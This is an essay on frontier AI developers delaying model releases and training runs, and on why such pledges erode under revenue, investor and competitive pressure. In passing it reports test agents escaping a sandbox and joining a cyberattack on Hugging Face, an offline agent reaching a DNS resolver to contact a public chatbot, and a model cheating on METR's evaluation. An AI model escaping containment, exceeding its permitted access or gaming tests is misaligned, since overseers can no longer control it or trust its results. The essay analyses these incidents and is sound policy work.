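Anthropic kept its first Claude from the public for about eleven months, from the spring of 2022 until March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT roughly seven months into that period. Unlike Google, Anthropic had no established business to protect, so its restraint is easier to attribute to worry about a race.

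Nobody can say how much Anthropic lost by holding back. ChatGPT became the product people thought of when they thought of AI, and Anthropic might have had some of that success. It might also have struggled to serve millions of users, since it was a small company with far less computing power than OpenAI could get from Microsoft.

OpenAI did not slow down, and it may have hurried to beat a chatbot launch that Anthropic had decided against. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that rumors of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI in the months before ChatGPT came out, and that OpenAI's leaders then pushed to release a chatbot within weeks.

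A competitor that hears about a model but not about the decision to withhold it will expect a release. Anthropic explained its decision publicly only in March 2023, when it was already deploying Claude. By keeping quiet, it avoided exciting customers and investors, which was one of its aims, but it gave OpenAI no reason to relax. The decision may still have done some good, because if releasing Claude in mid-2022 would have set off the same rush that ChatGPT did that winter, Anthropic delayed it by about half a year without any cooperation from its rivals.

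### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic again withheld a model that was apparently stronger than anything on the market, but this time it said so. It disclosed Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. The public had to wait about two months for an Anthropic model that led the field in general capability, until the company released Claude Fable 5 in June.

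Anthropic gave up whatever other customers would have paid for Mythos in those months, but its business did not visibly suffer. Its second-quarter revenue exceeded $11.5 billion, compared with $6.7 billion for OpenAI, according to *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (刘, 2026).

It is unclear when a rival caught up. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's June test that the results cannot show whether it had surpassed the early Mythos. In hacking, OpenAI had probably caught up by August 7, four months after the Mythos announcement. That day, it revealed that it was slowing the release of its upcoming model Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

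Of all the cases, this comes closest to a rival matching the restraint. OpenAI kept training, but it adopted a release approach similar to Anthropic's. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August both companies were offering some models to selected partners first and slowing the release of others. Anthropic's example may have contributed to OpenAI's change, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the risk-threshold policy it had adopted in 2023, also already required action once a model became dangerous enough.

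### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and, later that month, paused some of its training for two weeks.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, reports that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. OpenAI had resumed this training by the time of the announcement, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no end date, while the company studied how models behaved in smaller runs.

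This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had judged that Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and the company's framework committed it to pausing at that level. A written rule therefore contributed to the pause, although OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time.

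OpenAI's new monitoring will keep using computing power, which the company estimated at about 20% of what the monitored models consumed, 刘 reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the next model to come out soon despite the pause, and the pause to affect later ones. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, was on sale by September 11, five weeks after OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

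The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep some of its researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more would have left without it.

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause. Four days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. But it gained no clear advantage from continuing, as the two companies' scores were still about level in September. If Altman was right that the pause would delay later models, those scores came too early to show the pause's effect.

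### Nine hours in September

On September 12 the heads of four rival companies endorsed slower development within nine hours. Berkowitz reports that Dario Amodei published his essay at ten in the morning and that an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed shortly after noon. In the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through".

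Of the four, only Amodei committed his company to a step it would take alone, which was to let in embedded evaluators. Altman promised to do the same, and had just postponed OpenAI's stock market listing so the company could concentrate on safety. Musk and Hassabis named no model they would delay, so outsiders could not hold either of them to anything specific. Meta's chief executive was not among the four, and his company had released a new model in August and another by September.

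Late that night, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace the frontier without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to shape rules so that they hurt competitors) or an election stunt.

The challenge has some force because any leading company could in theory slow its own models at any time, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out. Altman partly accepted this when he acknowledged that OpenAI did not need a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. But under Sacks's test, refusing to act alone is proof of insincerity. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still doubt, as Anthropic did in June, that acting alone would help. Sacks had also spent the day promoting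 the argument that a slowdown would help China, so he was challenging companies to do something he thought unwise.

### OpenAI's second pause

The first test, which OpenAI did not choose, came eight days later, on September 20. An agent that was supposed to be offline reached a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026).

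OpenAI stopped training, evaluating, and running its most capable models. That was stricter than the summer pause and much stricter than withholding a product, because OpenAI's own researchers could not use the models either. The company promised to resume only after confirming the repair and attacking the system again itself to look for other gaps. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), it resumed on October 1, after 11 days.

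On September 28, OpenAI delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and the company wanted to balance this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Rivals had hardly any time to respond to the second pause, which OpenAI disclosed on September 25 and ended six days later. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, so even if a competitor had wanted to match the pause, it would have ended before the competitor's managers agreed on terms.

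The other developers' actions that autumn suggest that the September statements did not bind them much. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on November 29 Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In the essay that Hassabis endorsed, Amodei had given self-improvement as his first reason for slowing down. Hassabis had approved only a direction, so this breaks no promise, but it is hard to see it as a sign that Google had begun to hold back.

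### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Amodei announced three restrictions that Anthropic had adopted without a rival doing the same.

Anthropic's delay in pretraining is the most concrete example of a developer holding back. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training its next generation of models, and had therefore delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic mainly wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. It will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January. It will make that judgment itself, and Amodei did not publish a standard that outsiders could use to check it.

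Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous uses. The pause has no set end date and has already delayed some launches. During the pause, Anthropic can still use new models internally and offer them to chosen partners, as it did with Mythos.

The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a frontier-advancing model to improve later ones addresses part of that internal use. Amodei called the wait an experiment and suggested it might get longer. During those two weeks, Anthropic's researchers can continue the same work with the previous model, so they lose only the extra help the new model would have given, which is greater when the new model is a bigger advance.

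Amodei argued that a six-week delay is not trivial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The faster pace of research supports his argument. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, a six-week delay postpones about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. But in his September essay, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is less than an eighth of a year.

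Moving staff may set Anthropic back more than the delay itself, because a company can restart a training run in a day but needs longer to rebuild a team. Constantin reported that Anthropic had transferred dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for only 11 days, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Many things move a newly listed share, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, but they evidently did not expect it to ruin the company.

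Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. One asked whether it had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, which would make the pause part of its normal cycle. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The announcement doesn't settle the question, but the evaluators Anthropic has let in may be able to.

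OpenAI answered the same day with its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI therefore agreed with Anthropic about where development should eventually stop, but did not commit to any delay now. By December 5, rivals had known of Anthropic's delay for less than a week, and at least four weeks of the delay remained.

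### Whether slowing hands the lead to China

Sacks and others objected in September that Chinese developers will not slow down, so every month an American company waits brings them a month closer. Berkowitz found no comparable change of heart in China. Amodei accepts Sacks's premise, and wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

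The argument therefore depends on the size of the lead, and estimates differ. In November, Amodei said it was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's September scores imply that Moonshot, the best Chinese developer, is only about 4.4 months behind. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth of a 12-month lead but nearly a third of a 4.4-month one, so three such delays would use up almost all of the shorter lead.

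That calculation applies when every American developer waits. If Anthropic alone delays, OpenAI and Google continue, and the national lead is the lead held by whichever of them is further ahead. Anthropic then risks losing its place to them long before any Chinese developer overtakes the United States. The China objection is a serious reason to limit a collective slowdown, but a weak argument against a short delay by one company.

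The lead may also last longer than its length in months suggests. Chinese developers learn partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, so they have less to copy if the leaders release less. One commenter on Amodei's announcement suspected that American companies had recently made distillation much harder and that Chinese developers were falling behind as a result, though Epoch's September figures give this little support. A pause on general release does still make distillation harder. Better protection for weights matters even more, since a competitor that stole a finished model would close the whole gap at once.

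For an agreement with China, Amodei proposes slowing self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and argues that each side would give up relatively little strategic advantage. That would be true if both sides kept to the limit. If only one did, the advantage it lost would depend on how fast the other could improve its models, which the first side would find hardest to observe.

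### Whether the lead changed hands

Google is the only developer in these cases that clearly lost a leading position after holding back, and its models were competing for first place again by 2025. Anthropic let ChatGPT launch first in 2022 and was sharing the lead by 2026. After its summer pause, OpenAI was still level with Anthropic. These cases suggest that a developer can hold a model back for months without permanently falling behind, although a company with less money than Google might not have recovered.

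The table shows how much progress the field would normally make during each delay, based on Epoch AI's trends of 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year since.

| What the developer held back | Length | Progress in that time | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA | 22 months | 11 points | Exploited the delay |
| The first Claude | About 11 months | 5.5 points | Launched first, perhaps sooner because of rumors |
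| Claude Mythos Preview | About 2 months before Fable 5 | 2.3 points | Adopted similar limits on release |
| OpenAI's training, summer 2026 | 2 weeks | 0.5 points | Carried on, without a visible gain so far |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | 11 days | 0.4 points | Had too little time to respond |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks | At least 1.6 points | Too early to tell |

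The 2026 delays were all too small to stand out against the error of about 3 points in the index scores, so nobody could tell from the index alone that they had happened, let alone whether a competitor benefited. The two earlier delays were long enough to matter, but they came before developers were used to announcing such decisions.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay made rivals slow down, because rivals keep their training plans secret and no one else knows what they would have done otherwise. A competitor may appear to follow an example when both companies are reacting to the same event. Anthropic delayed its pretraining after OpenAI had paused twice, but the reasons Amodei gave in September were the speed of self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack. The attack would have alarmed him whether or not OpenAI had paused afterwards.

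OpenAI may not have delayed for safety. Some Chinese readers whom 刘 quotes wondered whether "paused for safety" would become developers' standard explanation for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders can't tell the two apart. If the summer run was already failing, OpenAI gave up nothing by pausing, and its rivals' decision to carry on is little evidence of how they would respond to a real sacrifice.

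The effects of the 2026 delays will also be hard to isolate. A model may reach customers many months after a company plans its training, so those effects will appear in 2027 releases, mixed with the effects of new chips, new laws and any later pauses. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of several developers' training schedules before a rival announced a delay with the schedules they adopted in the weeks after.

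## How revenue, fundraising and competition wear a pledge down

In 2022, when Amodei was by some accounts promising that Anthropic would not go first, the company had little revenue to lose by waiting. Even in 2023 it took in only $41 million. *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's finances (Parekh, 2026), reports that revenue then rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it was $16.8 billion. That is an annual rate more than a thousand times the 2023 figure, and the harm a broken promise would do to the company's reputation has surely not grown as much.

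Most of these figures come from the registration statement that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, as American companies must before they first sell shares to the public. The statement is also the fullest account of the pressures on a company that might want to hold back.

### Customers

Business customers can change AI suppliers quickly, and many use several at once. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 495 American business decision-makers in November 2025. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the survey found that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models had risen from 12% in 2023 to 40%. Menlo had an interest in reporting good news about Anthropic, and some of the change must be new spending rather than customers leaving a rival. Even so, a developer could lose market share as quickly as Anthropic gained it.

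Anthropic experienced some of this in the summer of 2026. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but grew 45% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown partly to a period when its models were weaker in practical use. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentioned a data retention problem with Claude Fable and the claim that people use AI less in the summer. Anthropic also expects growth to slow as it gets bigger, so it is unknown how much of the slowdown came from model quality.

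The capability indexes showed the two companies about level that September. If customers respond to differences that small, a deliberate three-month lag would presumably cost a developer much more revenue. However, growth was still 45% in three months, so customers kept buying more of Claude even though many of them thought a rival's model was better.

### Investors and staff

In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," Amodei said that month, according to Fortune (2026). He added that the company was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold.

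Investors at these prices are paying for future growth, and they expect most of it to go to the leaders, as Anthropic told them in its 2023 fundraising slides. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI in June but warned that the lead could be fleeting, since Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. Parekh reported that by late October, after the slower third quarter became known, some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5 to $1.7 trillion for Anthropic, down from the $2 trillion they had discussed earlier. Other news may have contributed to the drop, but a pledge to stay behind would also lead investors to expect slower growth for as long as the pledge lasted.

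A delay of a few months might have lowered Anthropic's share price, but it would not have threatened the company's survival. At the end of June, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding. It spent about $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, or 48 cents for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, its cash and investments would have covered computing costs for nearly six years with no revenue.

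Researchers can also put pressure on a pledge, because they can leave for a developer with a better model or a better offer. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay. AI companies also pay their staff partly in shares, so employees who argue for holding back may be arguing against their own financial interests. Some recruits push for restraint, since they chose their employer for its caution. Which group has more influence probably changes as a company grows, because people who joined a small laboratory out of worry about AI may later be outnumbered by people who joined once it was a very successful software business.

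### Computing contracts

Anthropic has promised to spend far more on computing than it has ever earned. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives a total of $750 billion, while Parekh counts about $800 billion. The largest items include about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google-designed chips supplied through Broadcom, and about $115 billion for Google's cloud services. If Anthropic pays for the leases evenly, they alone will cost about $32 billion a year, nearly half of what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

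Mills reports that some of the contracts require Anthropic to make minimum payments whatever the demand, although its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. If Anthropic failed to meet certain obligations, it could default on others too, have to repay debt early and lose access to computers.

In Schelling's house sale, the buyer makes a bet they will lose if they pay too much. Anthropic's computing contracts bind the company in a similar way, but to growth. A rival that reads about them has good reason to believe Anthropic will keep selling the most attractive models it can, and less reason to believe any promise to hold back.

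The contracts make a long pledge harder to keep than a short pause. A developer that stops training for six weeks can use its computers to serve customers or run safety experiments, but one that stays behind its rivals for years may not find enough customers to keep them in use.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Going public exposes a company to quarterly comparisons with its rivals. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a launch that the safety team wants to delay after the company has reserved computing capacity and promised customers delivery. To delay it, someone has to sign off on missing a revenue target. Sharma, who advises on AI standards, suggests that before approving any launch, boards have the finance chief model the effects of a 90-day delay, including those on cash and pay.

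Anthropic has some protection against impatient shareholders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. Outside investors therefore can't easily replace the managers over a bad quarter, though they can sell their shares. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that "the real test" would come if the public benefit became costly.

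Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. It conceded that this could conflict with its safety practices, and that capabilities might improve faster than it could develop and test the matching safeguards. It also warned that its own safety assessments could lead it to delay a release, restrict access or keep a model from general use. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the regulation it campaigns for could "slow our growth relative to competitors".

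Lawyers write such passages to protect a company from lawsuits, so the passages list almost everything that could go wrong and are a poor guide to what is likely. But Mowshowitz thought that in this filing Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He understood the company to be saying that it would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. Constantin reported that five weeks later Amodei announced that Anthropic alone was delaying its next model by six weeks, which he called "very substantial". Either the filing understated what the company was prepared to do, or its managers decided on the delay afterwards.

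The growth figures suggest roughly what a six-week delay might cost. If it pushed every subsequent sale back six weeks while revenue was growing 45% a quarter, Anthropic's revenue on any given date would be about 16% lower than otherwise, a loss of about $2.6 billion a quarter at the mid-2026 level. The loss would be smaller if existing models kept attracting customers during the delay, and larger if customers went to a rival and stayed there.

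### A pledge that lasts three years

Growth alone can undo a sincere promise. Suppose a developer has pledged to follow, but each year it has a model that it could release ahead of everyone else. Doing so would earn it an extra $0.5 billion in the first year, and this gain would double every year. Breaking the pledge would cost it $3 billion in lost reputation, whenever it did so. By the fourth year, the gain would be $4 billion, more than the developer would lose by breaking the pledge.

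The gain from breaking the pledge is $0.5 billion in the first year, $1 billion in the second and $2 billion in the third, so the managers keep it. In the fourth year the gain is $4 billion, and they break it. They never lied, and they could have predicted everything that happened.

At the start, these managers might well have wanted to make the pledge unbreakable. Suppose that being believed is worth $10 billion to the company over the four years, because it attracts recruits, reassures officials and calms rivals, but only if people expect the pledge to last. Keeping the pledge means giving up 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 4 = $7.5 billion, which leaves the company $2.5 billion better off. By the fourth year, though, the company has already had most of the benefit of being believed, and breaking the pledge brings in another $4 billion for a loss of $3 billion. Anyone who can do the same arithmetic will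 expect the company to break the pledge and won't believe it from the start, so the company never gets its $10 billion. This is the problem Kydland and Prescott described, with a developer in place of the government.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | First year in which breaking the pledge pays |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| The gain grows by half each year instead of doubling | 6 |
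| The gain grows tenfold each year | 2 |
| The loss of reputation is $6 billion | 5 |
| Critics have only an even chance of proving a breach | 3 |
| The managers also count the following year's gain | 3 |
| The loss of reputation doubles each year too | Never |

Doubling the penalty makes the pledge last only one more year, and a pledge meant to last ten years would need a penalty of more than $256 billion. Slower growth helps more, but Amodei was hoping for tenfold growth in early 2026. If the gain from going first had grown that fast, the pledge would have failed in its second year. The even chance of proving a breach is similar to what Anthropic's critics faced in 2024, when they could not agree on what the company had promised.

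The pledge lasts indefinitely only if the penalty for breaking it grows with the business. A real company's reputation probably becomes more valuable as it gains customers and attracts regulators' attention, so a fixed penalty of $3 billion is too pessimistic. A rival could also change the outcome by going ahead before the fourth year, because the developer could then follow without breaking its pledge.

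### How Anthropic's promise to pause ended

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a developer retreating from a written promise. The company adopted it in September 2023, when investors valued it at around $4 billion. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic wrote that following the scheme implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could scale faster than it could comply with the safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency such as reckless scaling by a rogue state.

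Anthropic had already loosened its policy before 2026. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Those thresholds were less specific than the original promise, which had also covered the tests that would warn of an approaching threshold. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up document that few people would have opened.

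The October 2024 revision also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, on the ground that Anthropic would be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to act.

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause. The company now publishes regular risk reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals on which it grades its own progress. The new version separates the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry. It keeps a narrower promise to delay, but *Time* reported that this applies only if Anthropic's leaders think both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

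Competitors' conduct can also affect whether Anthropic decides a model is safe enough. According to Sharma, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final judgment. But if they justify going ahead by relying heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risk other developers already create, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

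Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral promises no longer made sense when AI was advancing so fast and competitors were racing ahead. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that rivals would make similar commitments and that governments would turn them into law. Rivals did write policies, but binding rules on pausing never came. Testing also proved less conclusive than expected, and the company often could neither show that a model was dangerous nor rule it out. Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn. Tech Trenches summarizes his case as a claim that Anthropic has renewed its commitment to safety, since the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others race ahead.

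The same critic was unconvinced, and described the old promise as a brake that Anthropic had replaced with paperwork. Chris Painter of METR took a middle position, telling *Time* that he understood the reasons but feared that without clear thresholds the danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. The looser policy has some merit too, because a company that must halt whenever a test goes badly has a strong reason to decide that the test went well. An honest report of high risk may be more useful than a strict rule that the company applies dishonestly.

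Anthropic could have made Kaplan's main argument in 2023, since it already knew that its competitors might not stop. By February 2026 it had learned that no law was coming to help it, and it was also worth almost a hundred times as much. The lack of a law may be the only reason its managers changed their minds, but the higher valuation made keeping the promise far more expensive, and the timing closely fits the example above.

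### What this implies for a promise to follow

The old promise to pause depended on danger, not on rivals' progress, so it was not a non-advancement pledge. It is relevant because the same managers, under the same commercial pressures, were deciding whether to keep a costly promise that no outsider could enforce. The promise lasted about two and a half years, even though Anthropic had published it, tied it to tests and required the board's approval for changes, none of which it did for its supposed pledge to follow.

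In one respect, a pledge to follow should be easier to keep than a pledge to stand still. Kaplan worried about standing still while others moved ahead, but a follower may move as soon as they do, so it never has to fall far behind. The pledge becomes hard to keep when the follower's own model is the best and no competitor is close, because that is when customers and investors would reward it most for going ahead.

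The delay clause that remains in version 3.0 is closer to a non-advancement pledge, because it too applies only to a company that is leading. It also has the same problem of defining what counts as leading. Anthropic and OpenAI have been so close in 2026 that nobody could show from public scores that either was ahead, so the clause may never take effect.

### The July 2026 assessment

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts".

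Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, working mainly from public policies, research and company disclosures. The institute also sent a questionnaire, which five companies completed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The industry scored lowest on existential safety, which covers the danger of humans losing control of AI.

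The grades reflect the judgment of a panel that included several researchers well known for worrying about advanced AI, among them Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Mistral objected that the method penalizes developers who let customers download their models and add their own controls. Neither point much weakens the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. OpenAI, for example, wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

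The assessment is weaker evidence about causes. Four companies that compete for the same customers loosened similar promises. Commercial pressure would produce that pattern, but the companies may also have learned the same lessons about how hard the tests are to interpret. A company's practice can also be stricter or looser than its written policy. OpenAI stopped some of its training that same month after its agents took part in a cyberattack. But in April 2025, as Obsolete recalled, the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days.

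### Pioneers that lost

All of these pressures rest on the assumption that going first is profitable. Research on older industries suggests that people overestimate how profitable it is. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories for *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993). Earlier studies had found that the first company to sell a new kind of product usually kept a large share of the market, but they left out companies that had failed and often relied on survivors' own accounts of whether they had been pioneers. Golder and Tellis used publications from the time instead.

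"Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?" found that 47% of market pioneers had failed, and that pioneers held an average of 10% of the market. Companies that led during a market's early growth did much better, although they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Ampex, for instance, sold the first video recorders in the 1950s, but Japanese companies later made them cheap enough for home use.

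This may reassure a developer tempted to break its pledge. Waiting also saves money, which is why Microsoft for a time deliberately stayed slightly behind. But the study supports a pledge to follow less than it first appears to, because Golder and Tellis counted who entered a market first, not who had the best product at a given moment. Their successful latecomers won by overtaking the pioneer, often after large investments, whereas a developer that keeps a non-advancement pledge can only catch up with the leader. Thirteen years is also a very long time in a field where leaders change within months.

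Anthropic's history is similarly ambiguous, because after letting ChatGPT launch first, it recovered by competing for the lead rather than by continuing to wait.

### What Anthropic says it has given up

Amodei maintains that Anthropic has resisted these pressures more than its critics acknowledge. In his November essay, he wrote that "at many points" the company had given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for choices that fitted its mission. A year earlier, when annualized revenue had just reached $7 billion, he wrote that Anthropic would not build some products "even if they would make money".

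Amodei has given a figure for one such case, writing in February 2026 that Anthropic had forgone several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is a noticeable sacrifice for a company that earned $4.6 billion in 2025. The cutoff also served Anthropic's interests in some ways, because Chinese developers can use a model's answers to train competing models, and because Amodei was campaigning for stricter limits on what American companies could sell to China.

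The dispute with the Pentagon was potentially more expensive. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump directed federal agencies in February to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case and warned investors that the fight could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The refusal was a real risk when the company took it, but the cost has so far been hard to find in its accounts, and revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the ban.

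Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". His evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals for slowing AI all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

Anthropic lost some customers by turning away Chinese companies and refusing certain military work, but it could still sell its best model to everyone else. It came closest to making a follower's sacrifice when it held back the first Claude in 2022 and Claude Mythos in 2026. It had almost no revenue at stake in 2022, and although it had a great deal at stake in 2026, it held Mythos back for only about two months.

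## What could make a pledge binding

In the example of a pledge that lasted three years, the managers never lied. They kept the pledge while it required little sacrifice and broke it once they stood to gain by doing so. To make such a promise last, a developer has to put either the decision to keep it or the penalty for breaking it outside its managers' control. Arrangements that do this, such as contracts, charters and laws, are called commitment devices.

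Four questions help compare commitment devices: what the device binds, who can waive it, who would detect a breach, and what the penalty for a breach would be. The bet made by Schelling's house buyer does well on three of the four. It binds the price, the other parties can see what the buyer pays, and the buyer loses $5,000 for a breach. Its weakness is that the third party can waive it, and the seller can pay them to do so.

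### Reputation and costly signals

Of the devices that could make a pledge binding, a developer's reputation needs the least preparation. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner studied how developers and governments can use reputation in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The paper defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will make the sender lose something, such as money or standing, if the sender does not follow through. Because of that potential loss, an insincere developer is less likely to send one.

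The paper sorts these signals by when the developer bears the cost. A developer ties its hands when it makes a public promise to people who would punish a retreat. It sinks costs when it spends money up front that it can't recover, for example on testing facilities. It takes on installment costs when it agrees to keep paying, for example for continuous accounting of its computing power. Reducible costs also come up front, but the developer can earn them back over time, for example if models that are easier to interpret sell better.

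Sunk costs show that a developer is serious, but they don't help a pledge last, because the money is gone whether or not the developer keeps its word. When Anthropic kept its first Claude from the public in 2022, it gave up possible sales. That was good evidence of its intentions at the time, but it didn't make launching Claude 3 Opus more expensive two years later. Installment costs are more informative, because outsiders may notice when a developer stops paying.

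Imbrie and colleagues cited the delay of Claude's release as a costly signal, and contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. They wrote that Anthropic waited until another company had released a similarly capable product. Anthropic itself said only that the gap had shrunk, which is a looser condition. Toner, one of the co-authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time. Sam Altman objected to the paper, and a few weeks later the board briefly removed him as chief executive, for reasons that went well beyond this dispute.

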